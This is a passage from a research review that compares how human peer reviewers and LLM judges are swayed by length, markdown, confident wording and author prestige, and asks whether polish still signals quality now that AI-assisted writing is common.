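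The team picked ten papers and one review of each, then padded the reviews by hand. They repeated the summary in other sections, turned the headings of the review form into introductory sentences, wrote out answers that the reviewer had already given as multiple-choice ratings, and copied in the paper's abstract. The average review grew from 268 words to 755. The team randomly assigned each of 458 evaluators to the short or long version of one review. The evaluators had all reviewed or overseen other papers at the conference, and none had seen the original review.

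On a seven-point scale of quality, the short versions averaged 3.73 and the long ones 4.29. Goldberg and colleagues also report the effect as a probability:

τ = P(long scores higher) + ½ P(tie)

Both scores come from randomly chosen evaluators of the same review, one who saw the long version and one who saw the short version. If padding made no difference, τ would be 0.5, but it was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.69). It was about the same for ordinary reviewers (0.65) and for meta-reviewers (0.61), who are more senior and oversee the reviewing of many papers.

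The chance that the long version scores higher, minus the chance that the short one does, is 2τ − 1, or 0.28. This has the same form as Soumik's bias score *b*, which was 0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B on padded answers. The comparison is loose because the model compared both versions side by side, while each evaluator saw only one. Evaluators who saw both might have noticed that the longer review was mostly repetition.

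The evaluators also scored four specific qualities from −2 to 2. Coverage rose the most, by 0.83 points, which makes sense if people take length as a sign of thoroughness. But scores also rose for constructiveness (0.37 points), how well the review supported its judgements (0.31) and how well the reviewer understood the paper (0.25). A copied abstract isn't evidence that the reviewer understood the paper, though arguably useful to an evaluator who doesn't know it.

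In the same study, authors who rated reviews of their own papers scored those recommending acceptance 1.41 points higher than those recommending rejection, even after Goldberg and colleagues matched the reviews on length and on other people's ratings. The effect of tripling a review's length with filler was about 40% as large.

The experiment is limited because it used only ten reviews, and its evaluators were volunteers who knew they were in a study and whose scores had no consequences. It also doesn't show that padding a paper would help the paper. But in a later summary, Goldberg and colleagues note that length bias can distort people's opinions of how well language models perform. If an AI system writes longer reviews than people do, people may prefer its reviews partly for that reason.

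### A Nobel laureate's name

The strongest evidence of prestige bias comes from an experiment with one finance manuscript. Its two authors were Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel memorial prize in economics in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42. For *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022), the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the manuscript. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name, some only Inoua's, and some no name. Both men worked at Chapman University, so the institution didn't vary.

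The main comparison covers 313 reports from reviewers whose invitations had not mentioned an author. They agreed to review before they could know whose paper it was, so a liking for famous authors could not affect who took part. These were their recommendations:

| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65.3% | 24.8% | 7.9% | 2.0% |
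| None | 110 | 48.2% | 28.2% | 21.8% | 1.8% |
| Smith | 102 | 22.5% | 18.6% | 38.2% | 20.6% |

For the same manuscript, the share of reviewers recommending acceptance or minor revision was 9.9% with the unknown author's name, 23.6% with no name and 58.8% with the laureate's name. Compared with no name, the laureate's name raised the share by 35 percentage points and the unknown author's name lowered it by 14.

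The author's name also affected judgements it should not have affected. The journal asked reviewers six specific questions, and Smith's name raised the ratings on all of them, including whether the figures and tables were appropriate. Inoua's name lowered them on three, including whether the data supported the conclusions. Huber and colleagues suggest a halo effect, in which a good impression of one thing spreads to everything else, but they say their data can't test this.

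The effect of an author's name is probably smaller than the headline numbers in ordinary single-blind review, where reviewers often learn the name before they agree to read the paper. Huber and colleagues also tested this arrangement by naming an author in the invitation. Reviewers who accepted an invitation that named Inoua were kinder than those who learned his name later. Of those who accepted, 18.4% recommended acceptance or minor revision, compared with 51.4% when the invitation named Smith. The penalty for being unknown was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, but the advantage of being famous remained. Presumably some of the people who would have been hardest on an unknown author's paper had turned down the invitation.

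Researchers were also more likely to agree to review the paper when the invitation named its famous author. Of those who replied, 38.5% agreed when it named Smith, 30.7% when it named no author and 28.5% when it named Inoua.

The study used one manuscript in one field, which is a narrow basis for a general estimate. Reviewers were split on the paper even when no author was named, so opinions had plenty of room to move in either direction. A hopeless paper might have failed under any name. Few authors are as famous as Smith, so the gap between two ordinary professors is surely much smaller. Huber and colleagues add that racial discrimination may account for part of the difference, because Inoua is dark-skinned and Smith light-skinned. Reviewers also knew that their reports would form part of a study, though they didn't know its purpose.

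### Why a famous university made so little difference

A much broader experiment found that authors' apparent affiliations had almost no effect on ratings. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review of abstracts*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines, from astronomy to public health, to rate one abstract each. Everyone in a discipline read the same abstract, but its authors appeared to work at a top American university such as Harvard, a less prestigious American one, or a less prestigious one in another country. The scientists rated its originality, credibility, significance and clarity, for a total of 4 to 20 points.

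The affiliation made no clear difference. The 99% confidence intervals ruled out any effect on the total score larger than about 0.28 points, or 0.11 SD. The scientists also said whether they would open the full paper and whether they would accept the abstract for a conference, and the limit for these yes-or-no answers was about 0.21 SD. Only two of 36 comparisons within disciplines were statistically significant, and in one of those, political scientists were less willing to accept the abstract for a conference when it came from a top university. The results were similar among participants who could correctly answer a question about the affiliation afterwards, so overlooking it doesn't explain the lack of a clear effect. By a standard conversion, the gap between Inoua's 9.9% and Smith's 58.8% is about 1.4 SD, more than six times the limit for the yes-or-no answers.

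This may be because nothing was at stake. The scientists were filling in an online survey, and Nielsen and colleagues think the effect might be larger in real reviewing. But low stakes don't eliminate bias in general, since the economists who preferred edited papers and the evaluators who preferred padded reviews had nothing at stake either.

The difference between an abstract and a full manuscript doesn't explain much either. By the reasoning in Taylor and Yildirim's model, a reviewer with only an abstract should rely more on the affiliation than one with the full manuscript. Survey respondents may have just rated the words in front of them without trying very hard to judge the research.

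A better explanation is that the two experiments tested different cues. Huber and colleagues varied the person and held the university constant, while Nielsen and colleagues varied the university and used authors whom nobody would recognise. Smith's name identifies a particular person with a long record of important work. Reviewers learn much less from an unfamiliar name with "Harvard" beneath it, because thousands of people of varying ability work there. The results are compatible if reviewers respond strongly to personal fame and weakly to institutions. Earlier experiments on institutions, including trials that compared single-blind with double-blind review, had mixed results, roughly as one would expect from a small effect.

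Only about 7% of the scientists who received the survey completed it, and Nielsen and colleagues suggest that those most prone to status bias may have been less likely to respond. Some participants may also have guessed the study's purpose from names as famous as Harvard and Stanford and answered carefully, although each person saw only one abstract and had no other to compare it with.

The survey also required everyone to read the abstract. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that scientists may ignore work from less prestigious places without reading it, and a study of ratings would miss this.

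## How far model judges reward formatting, confident wording and prestige

Experiments on model judges are cheaper than experiments on human reviewers and usually much larger. Most judges in these experiments favour formatted answers, mark down papers full of hedges, and slightly favour authors at famous universities. The effects differ a lot between models, and some look less like bias once one checks exactly what the researchers changed.

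### Formatting and length

In each of Soumik's matched pairs, one answer used markdown, a simple markup for headings, bullet points and bold text, and the other was plain prose. The five judges, all from 2024 and 2025, had bias scores of 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro), 0.72 (Gemini 2.5 Flash), 0.68 (Claude Sonnet 4), 0.40 (Llama 3.3 70B) and 0.10 (GPT-4o).

The preference for markdown depended on the topic. On maths questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude both chose markdown in all 20 comparisons. On creative writing, Claude had no preference and GPT-4o preferred prose, with a score of −0.45. Soumik suggests that headings and lists may make technical answers easier to read, in which case part of the preference is a reasonable judgement about clarity. The comparison with the two human annotators covered only 30 pairs across five topics, which is too few to show whether people also like markdown more for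 maths.

The judges disagreed about length. On the padded pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.40, close to Llama's +0.44, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored +0.24. GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude −0.12. Claude's score means that it chose the shorter answer only six more times than the longer one in 50 pairs, so its apparent taste for brevity could well be chance. The gap between Claude and Llama is much harder to dismiss. (An earlier version of Soumik's paper confused length with position. A sentence saying that all five judges prefer concise answers survives in the revised text, but the revised figures contradict it.)

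When Soumik cut full answers to about 40% of their length, all five judges chose the complete version 88% to 100% of the time. So a judge like Llama seems to reward real content as well as filler.

When Soumik showed the judges two identical answers, the order hardly mattered, and no judge scored above 0.04 for order bias. That is an easy test, since a judge only has to recognize that the answers are the same. On ordinary pairs from MT-Bench, GPT-4o rated 4% as ties when it judged each pair once and 21% with the order-swapping fix, so order still affects many close calls.

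Researchers noticed these preferences almost as soon as they began using model judges. In *Style Over Substance*, which first appeared in 2023, Wu and Aji (2025) had GPT-4 write twelve versions of the answer to each of 40 general questions, varying the length, factual accuracy and quality of English. GPT-4, Claude-1 and two groups of people then compared the answers, and their choices were converted into Elo ratings, as in chess. With GPT-4 as judge, answers with several minor factual errors were rated 1206, while correct answers half as long were rated 1096, which means the flawed answer should win about 65% of the time.

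GPT-4 also rated fluent answers with major factual errors above accurate answers in poor English, at 861 against 771. The 20 human experts rated the accurate answers higher, at 1108 against 892. The model judges' preference for length is weaker evidence of bias, because the prompt told them to consider the level of detail. Wu and Aji found that every group of judges, human and model, favoured longer answers, and that GPT-4 was the most biased and the experts the least.

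Newer judges don't seem to be much steadier than GPT-4o. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) ran twelve bias tests on models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The tests changed things that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the answers or their emotional tone, and counted how many verdicts changed beyond what chance would produce. The median 2026 judge changed 9.7 verdicts in 100, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o and 14.0 for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. If more than 2 changed verdicts in 100 counts as a bias, the median 2026 judge was biased on 6 of the twelve tests and GPT-4o on 7. With a threshold of 10 in 100, the counts were 3 and 2.

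GPT-4o is a demanding standard because it had the weakest preference for markdown of Soumik's five judges. These averages also cover many things besides style. Still, they suggest that models don't lose such biases simply by getting better.

### Confident wording in scientific papers

*Style Over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of expressed confidence. It used 504 whole, anonymised papers from ICLR's 2026 reviewing cycle, half of which the conference had accepted. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper four times, once to imitate a native English speaker, once to imitate a non-native speaker, once to express high confidence and once to express low confidence.

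The prompts, which drew on research in linguistics, required Claude to keep every claim, number and citation. They also prohibited grammatical errors, so the non-native version differed mainly in its narrower range of words, stock phrases and sentence structures. Six models then reviewed each version separately and rated it from 1 to 10. The table shows how often each version of a paper got the higher rating; the rest were ties.

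| Reviewer | High confidence rated higher | Low confidence rated higher | Difference in mean rating | Native rated higher | Non-native rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 0.14 | 17% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 0.41 | 19% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 0.22 | 33% | 32% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 9% | 0.51 | 24% | 19% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 36% | 10% | 0.31 | 19% | 17% |
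| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 0.78 | 37% | 34% |

All six models significantly favoured the high-confidence version, and none significantly favoured either the native or the non-native version. The difference between the two percentages, a score like Soumik's, ranges from 0.09 for Gemini to 0.43 for Gemma on confidence, and from −0.02 to 0.05 on language proficiency. Gemini's score probably understates its bias because its ratings were the noisiest, with a standard deviation of 1.24 points across ten reviews of the same paper, compared with about 0.5 for four of the other models.

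The average differences in rating are small, but they matter for papers near the cutoff. If a rating of 5 or higher means acceptance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 21.0% of the papers only in the high-confidence version and 2.8% only in the low-confidence version. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 5.6% and 1.0%. Gemma and Qwen almost never changed a decision, but only because they rated nearly everything well above the cutoff, which also makes them fairly useless for deciding which papers to accept.

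Of the three commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 best matched human ratings of the original papers, but it also had the strongest preference for confident wording, with a ratio of seven to one over the reverse. A conference that chose its model reviewer by agreement with human ratings could therefore end up with the one most affected by hedging.

The result on language proficiency is encouraging but limited. Four of the six models gave the native version higher marks for clarity, but this did not significantly affect any model's overall rating. A judge that treats clarity as one criterion among several should behave like this. The models could presumably have penalised the non-native version, because when Macharla Vasu and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to give substantial weight to style, it favoured the native version 6.8 times as often as the non-native one. But the experiment deliberately excluded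 missing plurals and articles, which often occur in real non-native writing and made some human reviewers suspicious.

Confidence also outweighed proficiency. On a subset of 126 papers, all six models more often favoured a confident version in non-native English over a hedged version in native English, and the preference was significant for four of them.

### A penalty for hedging

The model reviewers penalized low-confidence wording more consistently than they rewarded high-confidence wording. Compared with the original text, the low-confidence version scored lower with all six reviewers, but the high-confidence version scored significantly higher with only two, GPT-5.5 and Gemma. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini scored the original higher than the high-confidence version. Making a normal paper sound more confident is therefore unlikely to raise its score much.

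One reason is that the original papers were already confident. They had 1.5 hedges, such as "may" and "suggests", per 1,000 words, compared with 0.8 in the high-confidence version and 13.6 in the low-confidence version. The low-confidence rewrite therefore changed the level of hedging far more than the high-confidence rewrite did. The originals are also an imperfect baseline, because the rewriting prompts removed references to appendices, which the unmodified papers presumably kept.

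Macharla Vasu and colleagues then used word lists to edit hedges and boosters separately, without changing the surrounding text. When they raised the high-confidence version to 7.0 hedges per 1,000 words, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the edited version higher for 6% of papers and the unedited one higher for 39%. This gap is almost the same as the one between the full high- and low-confidence rewrites, so hedges alone seem able to produce the whole effect. GPT-5.5 and Gemini also gave the version with added hedges lower scores. Removing boosters changed only Claude's scores. Adding boosters to the heavily hedged version lowered scores from all three models, possibly because sentences that contain both "clearly" and "possibly" read badly.

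One objection to calling any of this style bias is that adding a hedge also weakens a claim. Macharla Vasu and colleagues checked the content in several ways, but some of their checks are insensitive to this kind of change. The low-confidence passages had nine times as many hedges as the originals, yet their average similarity to the originals was 0.998 on a scale where 1 is identical.

AlignScore, a model that estimates whether one text is factually consistent with another, gave the low-confidence version 0.895, the lowest score of the four rewrites, and the high-confidence version 0.965. Removing the hedges and boosters raised the low-confidence score to 0.935, so they accounted for more than half of the gap and other changes accounted for the rest.

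Some of the paper's examples also change the meaning. In one, the original sentence says that a rewrite "should preserve" the scientific content, and the high-confidence version changes this to "preserves", which turns a requirement into a result. In another, the low-confidence version changes "evaluate" to "attempt to assess", and a reviewer could reasonably think less of a method if its authors only attempted to assess it.

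The objection explains part of the effect, but probably not all of it. A judge has good reason to rate a paper's significance lower if it makes weaker claims, but less reason to lower its evidence score, which in this study depended on whether the paper's experiments supported its claims. The same experiments should support a cautious claim at least as well as a bold one. Yet all six reviewers gave the high-confidence version higher marks for evidence and soundness as well as significance.

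Authors know their own experiments, so their hedges may point to problems that the text doesn't describe. A reviewer could sensibly infer this about a human author, and the reviewing models couldn't know that another model had added the hedges. On balance, the experiment shows that heavy hedging lowers papers' marks below what they deserve, but the size of the effect reflects some legitimate reactions as well as bias. The experiment also used far more hedging than these authors normally do.

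There is less evidence from outside science. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) tested how models score job interview answers and found that they gave low scores to hedged answers with sound content. In one case, Llama 3.1 8B gave a 1 to an answer beginning "I try to take it constructively", citing a lack of detail. That criticism seems fair, since the answer was a single sentence.

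### Ideas with and without substance

The judge in that experiment could check the methods and results of complete papers, but a short research idea gives it less to check. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called SciStyleBench from 600 ideas in published papers, each written in 15 variants. Some variants changed only the style, for example by making the idea sound visionary or overconfident. Others changed the substance by removing the support for an idea, adding a logical flaw or adding useful information.

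Their Style Bias Index is the average size of the difference between the judge's score for a restyled idea and its score for a simple paraphrase:

SBI = average of |J(restyled) − J(paraphrased)|

(The published formula also subtracts a plain version's score from both terms, but that cancels out.) Two other measures test whether the judge recognises substance. The first is the share of pairs in which it scores the stronger version of an idea higher, and the second is the same share when the weaker version has the more impressive style.

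Across four general-purpose models, the index averaged 0.566 points. The judges scored the stronger idea higher in 50.4% of ordinary pairs and 55.4% of pairs where style favoured the weaker idea. Ties count as failures, so a rate near 50% doesn't mean the judges were guessing, but it is still a poor result for a system meant to pick ideas worth pursuing.

The averages also hide large differences between models. Without any background literature, Qwen3.5-4B scored the stronger version higher in 86% of ordinary pairs, while Llama 3.1 8B did so in 2%. Style affected clarity scores most, which is partly reasonable, but it affected feasibility scores second most, which is harder to defend.

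The index ignores the sign of each difference, so it can't show whether a grand style raises or lowers an idea's score. A judge whose scores vary randomly would also get a positive index, even if style had no effect on them. The effect on selection is easier to interpret. When Ji and colleagues ranked all 600 ideas in a new style, 4.6% of the top 5 and 15.9% of the top 30 changed, though some of this could also be noise.

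Human annotators judged that about 93% of a sample of style-only rewrites preserved the substance. The figure fell to 87.5% for the variant with the most hype, so some of the apparent bias for that variant is probably a reaction to changed content.

A low index can also be misleading. OpenReviewer, a model trained to review papers, had an index of only 0.078 when it could see literature from the idea's field, but it also never scored the stronger idea higher. Style barely affected its scores because it gave almost everything the same score.

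### Universities and publication records

The two main studies of prestige add an author's details to a paper without changing its text. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2026) had nine models review 252 papers submitted to ICLR in 2025, each under the names of eight highly ranked universities and eight weaker ones. All nine favoured the stronger universities, but most comparisons were ties. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite had the largest gap. It rated accepted papers higher with a strong university in 25.2% of comparisons and with a weak one in 7.4%. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 1.7% and 1.1%.

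The study also looked for hidden preferences. A model assigns a probability to each possible rating before it outputs one, and these probabilities give an average, or "soft", rating:

soft rating = Σ r × P(r)

where r runs from 1 to 10. On soft ratings, Llama 3.1 70B favoured the strong university in 56.8% of comparisons and the weak one in 27.7%. *Justice in Judgment* suggests that training has taught models to hide a bias that remains underneath.

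Rounding is a simpler explanation than training that teaches the model to hide a preference. Suppose a model gives a paper a 60% chance of a 6 and a 40% chance of a 7 when it lists one university, and 55% and 45% when it lists another. The soft rating rises from 6.40 to 6.45, but the model outputs 6 both times. Soft ratings do show that the preference has a consistent direction, but the percentages don't measure its size, because a difference of 0.01 counts as a win.

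The study's choice of universities makes prestige hard to separate from nationality. The strong group includes MIT, Cambridge and Tsinghua. Half of the universities in the weak group are in Vietnam, Zimbabwe, Ethiopia and Nigeria, which have no universities in the strong group. The authors' names also matched their universities' countries. One of Gemini's reviews included the comment that an affiliation with the University of Lagos "raises a flag for potential resource constraints". That comment could reflect the university's location in Nigeria as much as its ranking.

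Personal details about the author had larger effects. Each model rated a paper higher when its author had 100 top-tier publications than when the author had none in at least 20% to 50% of comparisons, and the reverse was rare. Four models favoured a senior researcher over an undergraduate in more than a quarter of comparisons on accepted papers. This resembles the evidence on human reviewers, in which a laureate's name had a very large effect and a university had almost none. However, a stated publication count is a much more explicit cue than a name, and few title pages include one.

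Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, avoided the problem with nationality by pairing Harvard and Stanford with less prestigious public universities in the same states. They put 40 invented names and the four affiliations on ten articles from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, and had GPT-4o mini act as editor and reviewer. The less prestigious affiliations lowered quality scores by about 1.0% when the model acted as editor and 0.6% when it acted as reviewer. These affiliations also raised the share of recommendations to reject from 6.7% to 7.2%, but this increase was only just statistically significant and is less robust than the drop in quality scores.

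The study's 402,500 responses give precise estimates of how one small model treats ten papers, but those estimates are much less precise for papers in general. The journal had published all ten, so they were far from the borderline, where a small effect could change a decision. Howell and colleagues therefore expect larger effects on weaker papers, which is plausible but untested.

Most surprisingly, they found that naming an author lowered the reviewer's rejection rate by 1.7 percentage points compared with naming nobody. This is more than three times the effect of a prestigious affiliation, so even an author at a less prestigious university apparently did better than an anonymous one. By contrast, human reviewers in the finance experiment treated an unknown author much more harshly than an anonymous one.

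Neither study tested a truly famous person's name. The closest evidence is an experiment on more than 1,000 economics papers, cited by Howell and colleagues. Models rated papers higher when they carried the names of top male economists or elite institutions than when they were anonymous.

### Where these preferences might come from

Model judges' style bias may come from human raters. Developers train chatbots partly on people's choices between pairs of answers, so the models learn any preference for style that the raters have. The raters in Wu and Aji's study favoured longer answers. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that participants in every language it tested relied too heavily on answers with phrases expressing certainty, and so risked accepting wrong ones. That study measured trust, though, and raters may behave differently when choosing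 between two answers.

Training on human choices could give models a stronger preference for markdown than people have. Suppose raters choose the formatted version 57% of the time when two answers have the same content. A model predicting their choices will be right most often if it picks the formatted version every time, so a mild human preference can become a nearly absolute one in the model, much as it did on Soumik's maths questions. This is only a possible mechanism, and it doesn't explain why GPT-4o's preference is so weak.

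The other main possible explanation is familiarity. A judge that favours text resembling its own would also favour fluent, well-organised answers, because chatbots tend to write that way. Researchers usually measure familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model can easily predict each word of a text. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports that earlier work by Wataoka and colleagues linked low perplexity to self-preference, the tendency of judges to favour their own answers.

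In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model ranked its own answers to medical questions more favourably than outside judges did, even when the answers were unlabelled. Showing who had written each answer made the bias about 8% smaller, so the bias didn't depend on labels. The paper suggests that the models may favour the style of their own answers or the kinds of evidence they cite.

Familiarity explains only part of judges' preferences. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared answers in different languages and found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and preference, or 9% to 16% of the variation. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) looked only at the texts most predictable to each judge. On coding problems, the judges still clearly favoured their own output, with a ratio of 1.48, where 1 means no self-preference.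 On health questions the ratio was 1.03, so familiarity could account for much of the effect there.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) provides stronger evidence against familiarity. Judges gave their own output an average score of 5.16 when it was labeled as theirs and 4.60 when it was labeled as another model's. The text was the same, so familiarity can't explain the difference. This shows that labels matter but doesn't rule out an effect of style. The paper's other experiment removed each model's stylistic habits from the material, and those habits are what a judge would find familiar. None of these studies tested whether familiarity causes judges to favor markdown or penalize hedges.

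A preference for famous universities probably has a different source, since a university's name is unrelated to the judge's own writing style. Howell and colleagues think that models learn to associate prestige with merit from their training data. To test this, they had a related model, GPT-4.1 nano, invent 8,000 CVs for the same names and universities. The invented academics at prestigious universities had more publications and citations and were far more likely to have tenure, although tenure is in fact more common at less research-intensive institutions.

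The CVs also complicate this explanation. In them, the model gave tenure to 54.6% of the men and 31.1% of the women, a wider gap than the real one, yet gender had almost no overall effect on the reviews. An association in a model therefore doesn't always affect its verdicts. Howell and colleagues suggest that developers have trained models not to act on gender and race but have done nothing similar for prestige. If so, the bias towards prestigious universities might be fairly easy to remove through training, but nobody has shown this yet.

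### People and models compared

People and models mostly have the same biases, though few of the experiments are similar enough to compare how strong those biases are. The clearest difference in strength is for markdown, which most of Soumik's judges favored much more than the human annotators did. The biases differ in direction in three cases: some models don't share the human preference for length, GPT-4 and the human experts differed on whether bad grammar is worse than bad facts, and naming an unknown author made people judge a paper less favorably but GPT-4o mini judge it more favorably.

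No human experiment like the one on ICLR papers has tested confident wording. The closest is the study of professional editing, in which editors removed hedges along with many other faults.

| Cue | Human evidence | Model evidence | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markdown | Two annotators chose it 57% of the time | Four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time and GPT-4o 53% (Soumik) | Same, but stronger in most models |
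| Extra length | Padded reviews scored 4.29 out of 7 and short ones 3.73 (Goldberg and colleagues) | From +0.44 for Llama to −0.12 for Claude (Soumik) | Same for three judges, little or no preference for two |
| Non-native English | Abstracts with errors scored lower, but inconclusively (Politzer-Ahles and colleagues) | No significant effect on overall ratings when the text had no errors (Macharla Vasu and colleagues) | Unclear, since the tests differ |
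| Poor grammar against major factual errors | Experts preferred the accurate answer in poor English | GPT-4 preferred the fluent answer with errors (Wu and Aji) | Opposite |
| Confident wording | Editing that removed hedges, among other changes, raised quality ratings by 0.20 SD (Feld and colleagues) | All six models rated heavily hedged papers lower (Macharla Vasu and colleagues) | Probably the same |
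| Prestigious university | No clear effect, and at most about 0.11 SD on the total score (Nielsen and colleagues) | Quality scores about 1% lower without it (Howell and colleagues) | Small in models, undetected in people |
| Author's fame or record | 58.8% favourable reports for a laureate and 9.9% for an unknown author (Huber and colleagues) | Authors with 100 top-tier publications often rated higher and rarely lower (*Justice in Judgment*) | Same |
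| Unknown author against no name | Favourable reports fell from 23.6% to 9.9% (Huber and colleagues) | Naming an author lowered rejections by 1.7 points (Howell and colleagues) | Opposite |

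## Whether polish and reputation are evidence of quality

Human reviewers and model judges both respond to how a paper reads and who wrote it. Whether that is a mistake depends partly on whether good papers read better and come from better-known people.

### How a cue becomes evidence

A cue such as polish or reputation is evidence of quality if strong work has it more often than weak work does. It isn't enough that most strong work has it, because most weak work may too.

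Suppose that 30% of the papers sent to a journal are strong, and that 80% of the strong papers and 40% of the weak ones are polished. Out of 100 papers, 24 are strong and polished, and 28 are weak and polished, so a polished paper has a 46% chance (24/52) of being strong. Of the 48 unpolished papers, only 6 are strong, or 12.5%. An editor who had no time to read the papers would therefore raise the chance of picking a strong one from 30% to 46% by choosing among the polished papers instead of at random.

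The same calculation is shorter in odds:

odds after seeing the cue = odds before × P(cue | strong) / P(cue | weak)

The odds start at 3 to 7. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio, 0.8/0.4 = 2, gives odds of 6 to 7, which is a probability of 46% again. A cue with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so it is not evidence of quality.

Now suppose that writing tools make 90% of strong papers and 90% of weak ones polished. The ratio falls to 1, and a polished paper is strong with probability 30%, the same as a paper picked at random. An editor could easily miss this change, since polished papers look as good as they used to. Polish can even become evidence of weakness. If 95% of weak papers and 80% of strong ones are polished, the probability that a polished paper is strong falls to 27%.

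Polish or reputation is also useful to a judge only if it adds to what the judge learns by reading, so it helps careful readers less than careless ones.

### After polish became cheap

AI-assisted writing is now normal in at least one large field. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, estimate that 89% of open-access biomedical papers from December 2025 had some AI help. They tracked 379 words, such as "delves" and "potential", that became much more common after ChatGPT's release. They extended each word's 2018–2022 trend to estimate the share of papers that would contain it without AI. If that expected share is *p* and the actual share is *q*, at least (*q* − *p*)/(1 − *p*) of the papers had AI help. The word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts against an expected 33%, which gives a minimum of 25%. Looking for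 many words at once raises the estimate to 89%.

The 89% is close to the 90% in the example, but it measures AI use rather than polish, and it doesn't separate strong papers from weak ones. Another of their results is more relevant to polish. Before 2023, these words appeared much less often in papers from countries where most people aren't native English speakers than in papers from English-speaking countries. By 2025 the gap had almost closed, so reviewers can no longer use this vocabulary to judge an author's command of English.

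In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues tested whether a paper's prose still predicts how it fares. *Science* published the study in December 2025, and a longer version followed in January 2026. The team collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before or without peer review) from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN.

To detect AI assistance, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT's release and compared the words in the originals with those in the rewrites. They then treated each later abstract as a mixture:

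word pattern = (1 − α) × human pattern + α × AI pattern

Here α is the share of sentences that AI has altered. Kusumegi and colleagues chose the value that best fitted the abstract's words, and counted a preprint as AI-assisted if α was above 0.1. In their supplement, they report that α correlated at 0.64 with the scores of GPTZero, a commercial detector, but only at 0.15 to 0.30 with those of another method.

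They measured the complexity of the writing with a reversed version of a standard readability score:

complexity = 1.015 × words per sentence + 84.6 × syllables per word − 206.835

The researchers measured quality by whether a journal or conference had published the preprint by June 2024. This part of the study used only the roughly 260,000 preprints posted since the start of 2023, not all 2.1 million. They repeated the analysis with reviewers' scores for about 7,200 papers submitted to ICLR in 2024.

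Papers with more complex prose were more likely to have been published if they showed no detectable AI help, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. ICLR scores showed the same reversal, as did the results for long words and promotional language, although the pattern was much weaker for sentence length. Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI-generated language "often disguises weak scientific contributions".

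The reversal is statistically clear but small. If an arXiv preprint has a 50% chance of publication and its abstract is made 20 points more complex, roughly the effect of adding 20 words to every sentence, the published coefficients imply that its chance rises to 51% without AI help and falls to 49% with it, after controls for field and month. Without those controls, the figures are 52% and 45.5%. In the invented example, polish multiplied the odds that a paper was strong by six. Here, 20 points of complexity multiply the odds of publication by less than 1.1 even in papers without AI help, so complex prose was never much of a guide and editors haven't lost much.

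Complexity also differs from polish. A high complexity score means that a text is hard to read, while the professional editors in Feld and colleagues' experiment made papers slightly easier to read. The complexity study is therefore mainly about the effect of sounding learned.

Using publication as the measure of quality creates a bigger problem, because publication depends on reviewers. Some of the reviewers Lepp and Smith interviewed distrusted papers that sounded like ChatGPT. If many reviewers felt that way, ornate AI prose would lower a paper's chances even when the research was equally good. The detector also misses papers whose authors heavily edit the AI's text, so the papers it flags may come disproportionately from careless authors. The data fit the claim that complex AI prose hides weak research, but they can't rule out these other explanations.

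*LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) offers some evidence on the other side. It analyzed 69,209 health informatics articles and concluded that AI-assisted writing isn't simply a marker of lower quality. But all of the articles had already been published, so the result reveals little about papers that reviewers rejected.

Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors who can no longer rely on prose will rely more on authors' pedigree and institutions. This is plausible, but their study didn't test it. Such a shift would hurt many of the researchers AI tools have helped most. On bioRxiv, researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions posted 89% more preprints after they began using AI, relative to similar researchers who didn't. For researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, the increase was 40%.

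### When a longer answer deserves to win

Length differs from polish because a longer answer can contain more of what the reader asked for. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, try to separate this from a mere liking for length. They start from the win rate, the share of pairwise comparisons that a model's answers win against a reference model's, and assume that a judge's view of quality has two parts:

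quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability covers things like correctness, consistency and lack of abuse, and doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer given the question, measured by conditional entropy. It usually grows with length, but repeating a paragraph doesn't increase it.

The researchers tested each part separately, with GPT-4 as both writer and judge, and found that GPT-4 rewarded added content, not just added words. Answers pasted three times in a row won less than half of their comparisons with the ordinary answers. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also did much worse than the ordinary ones, despite having similar information mass. Asking only for more detail raised the win rate to 65.8%, while asking for brevity lowered it to 16.0%.

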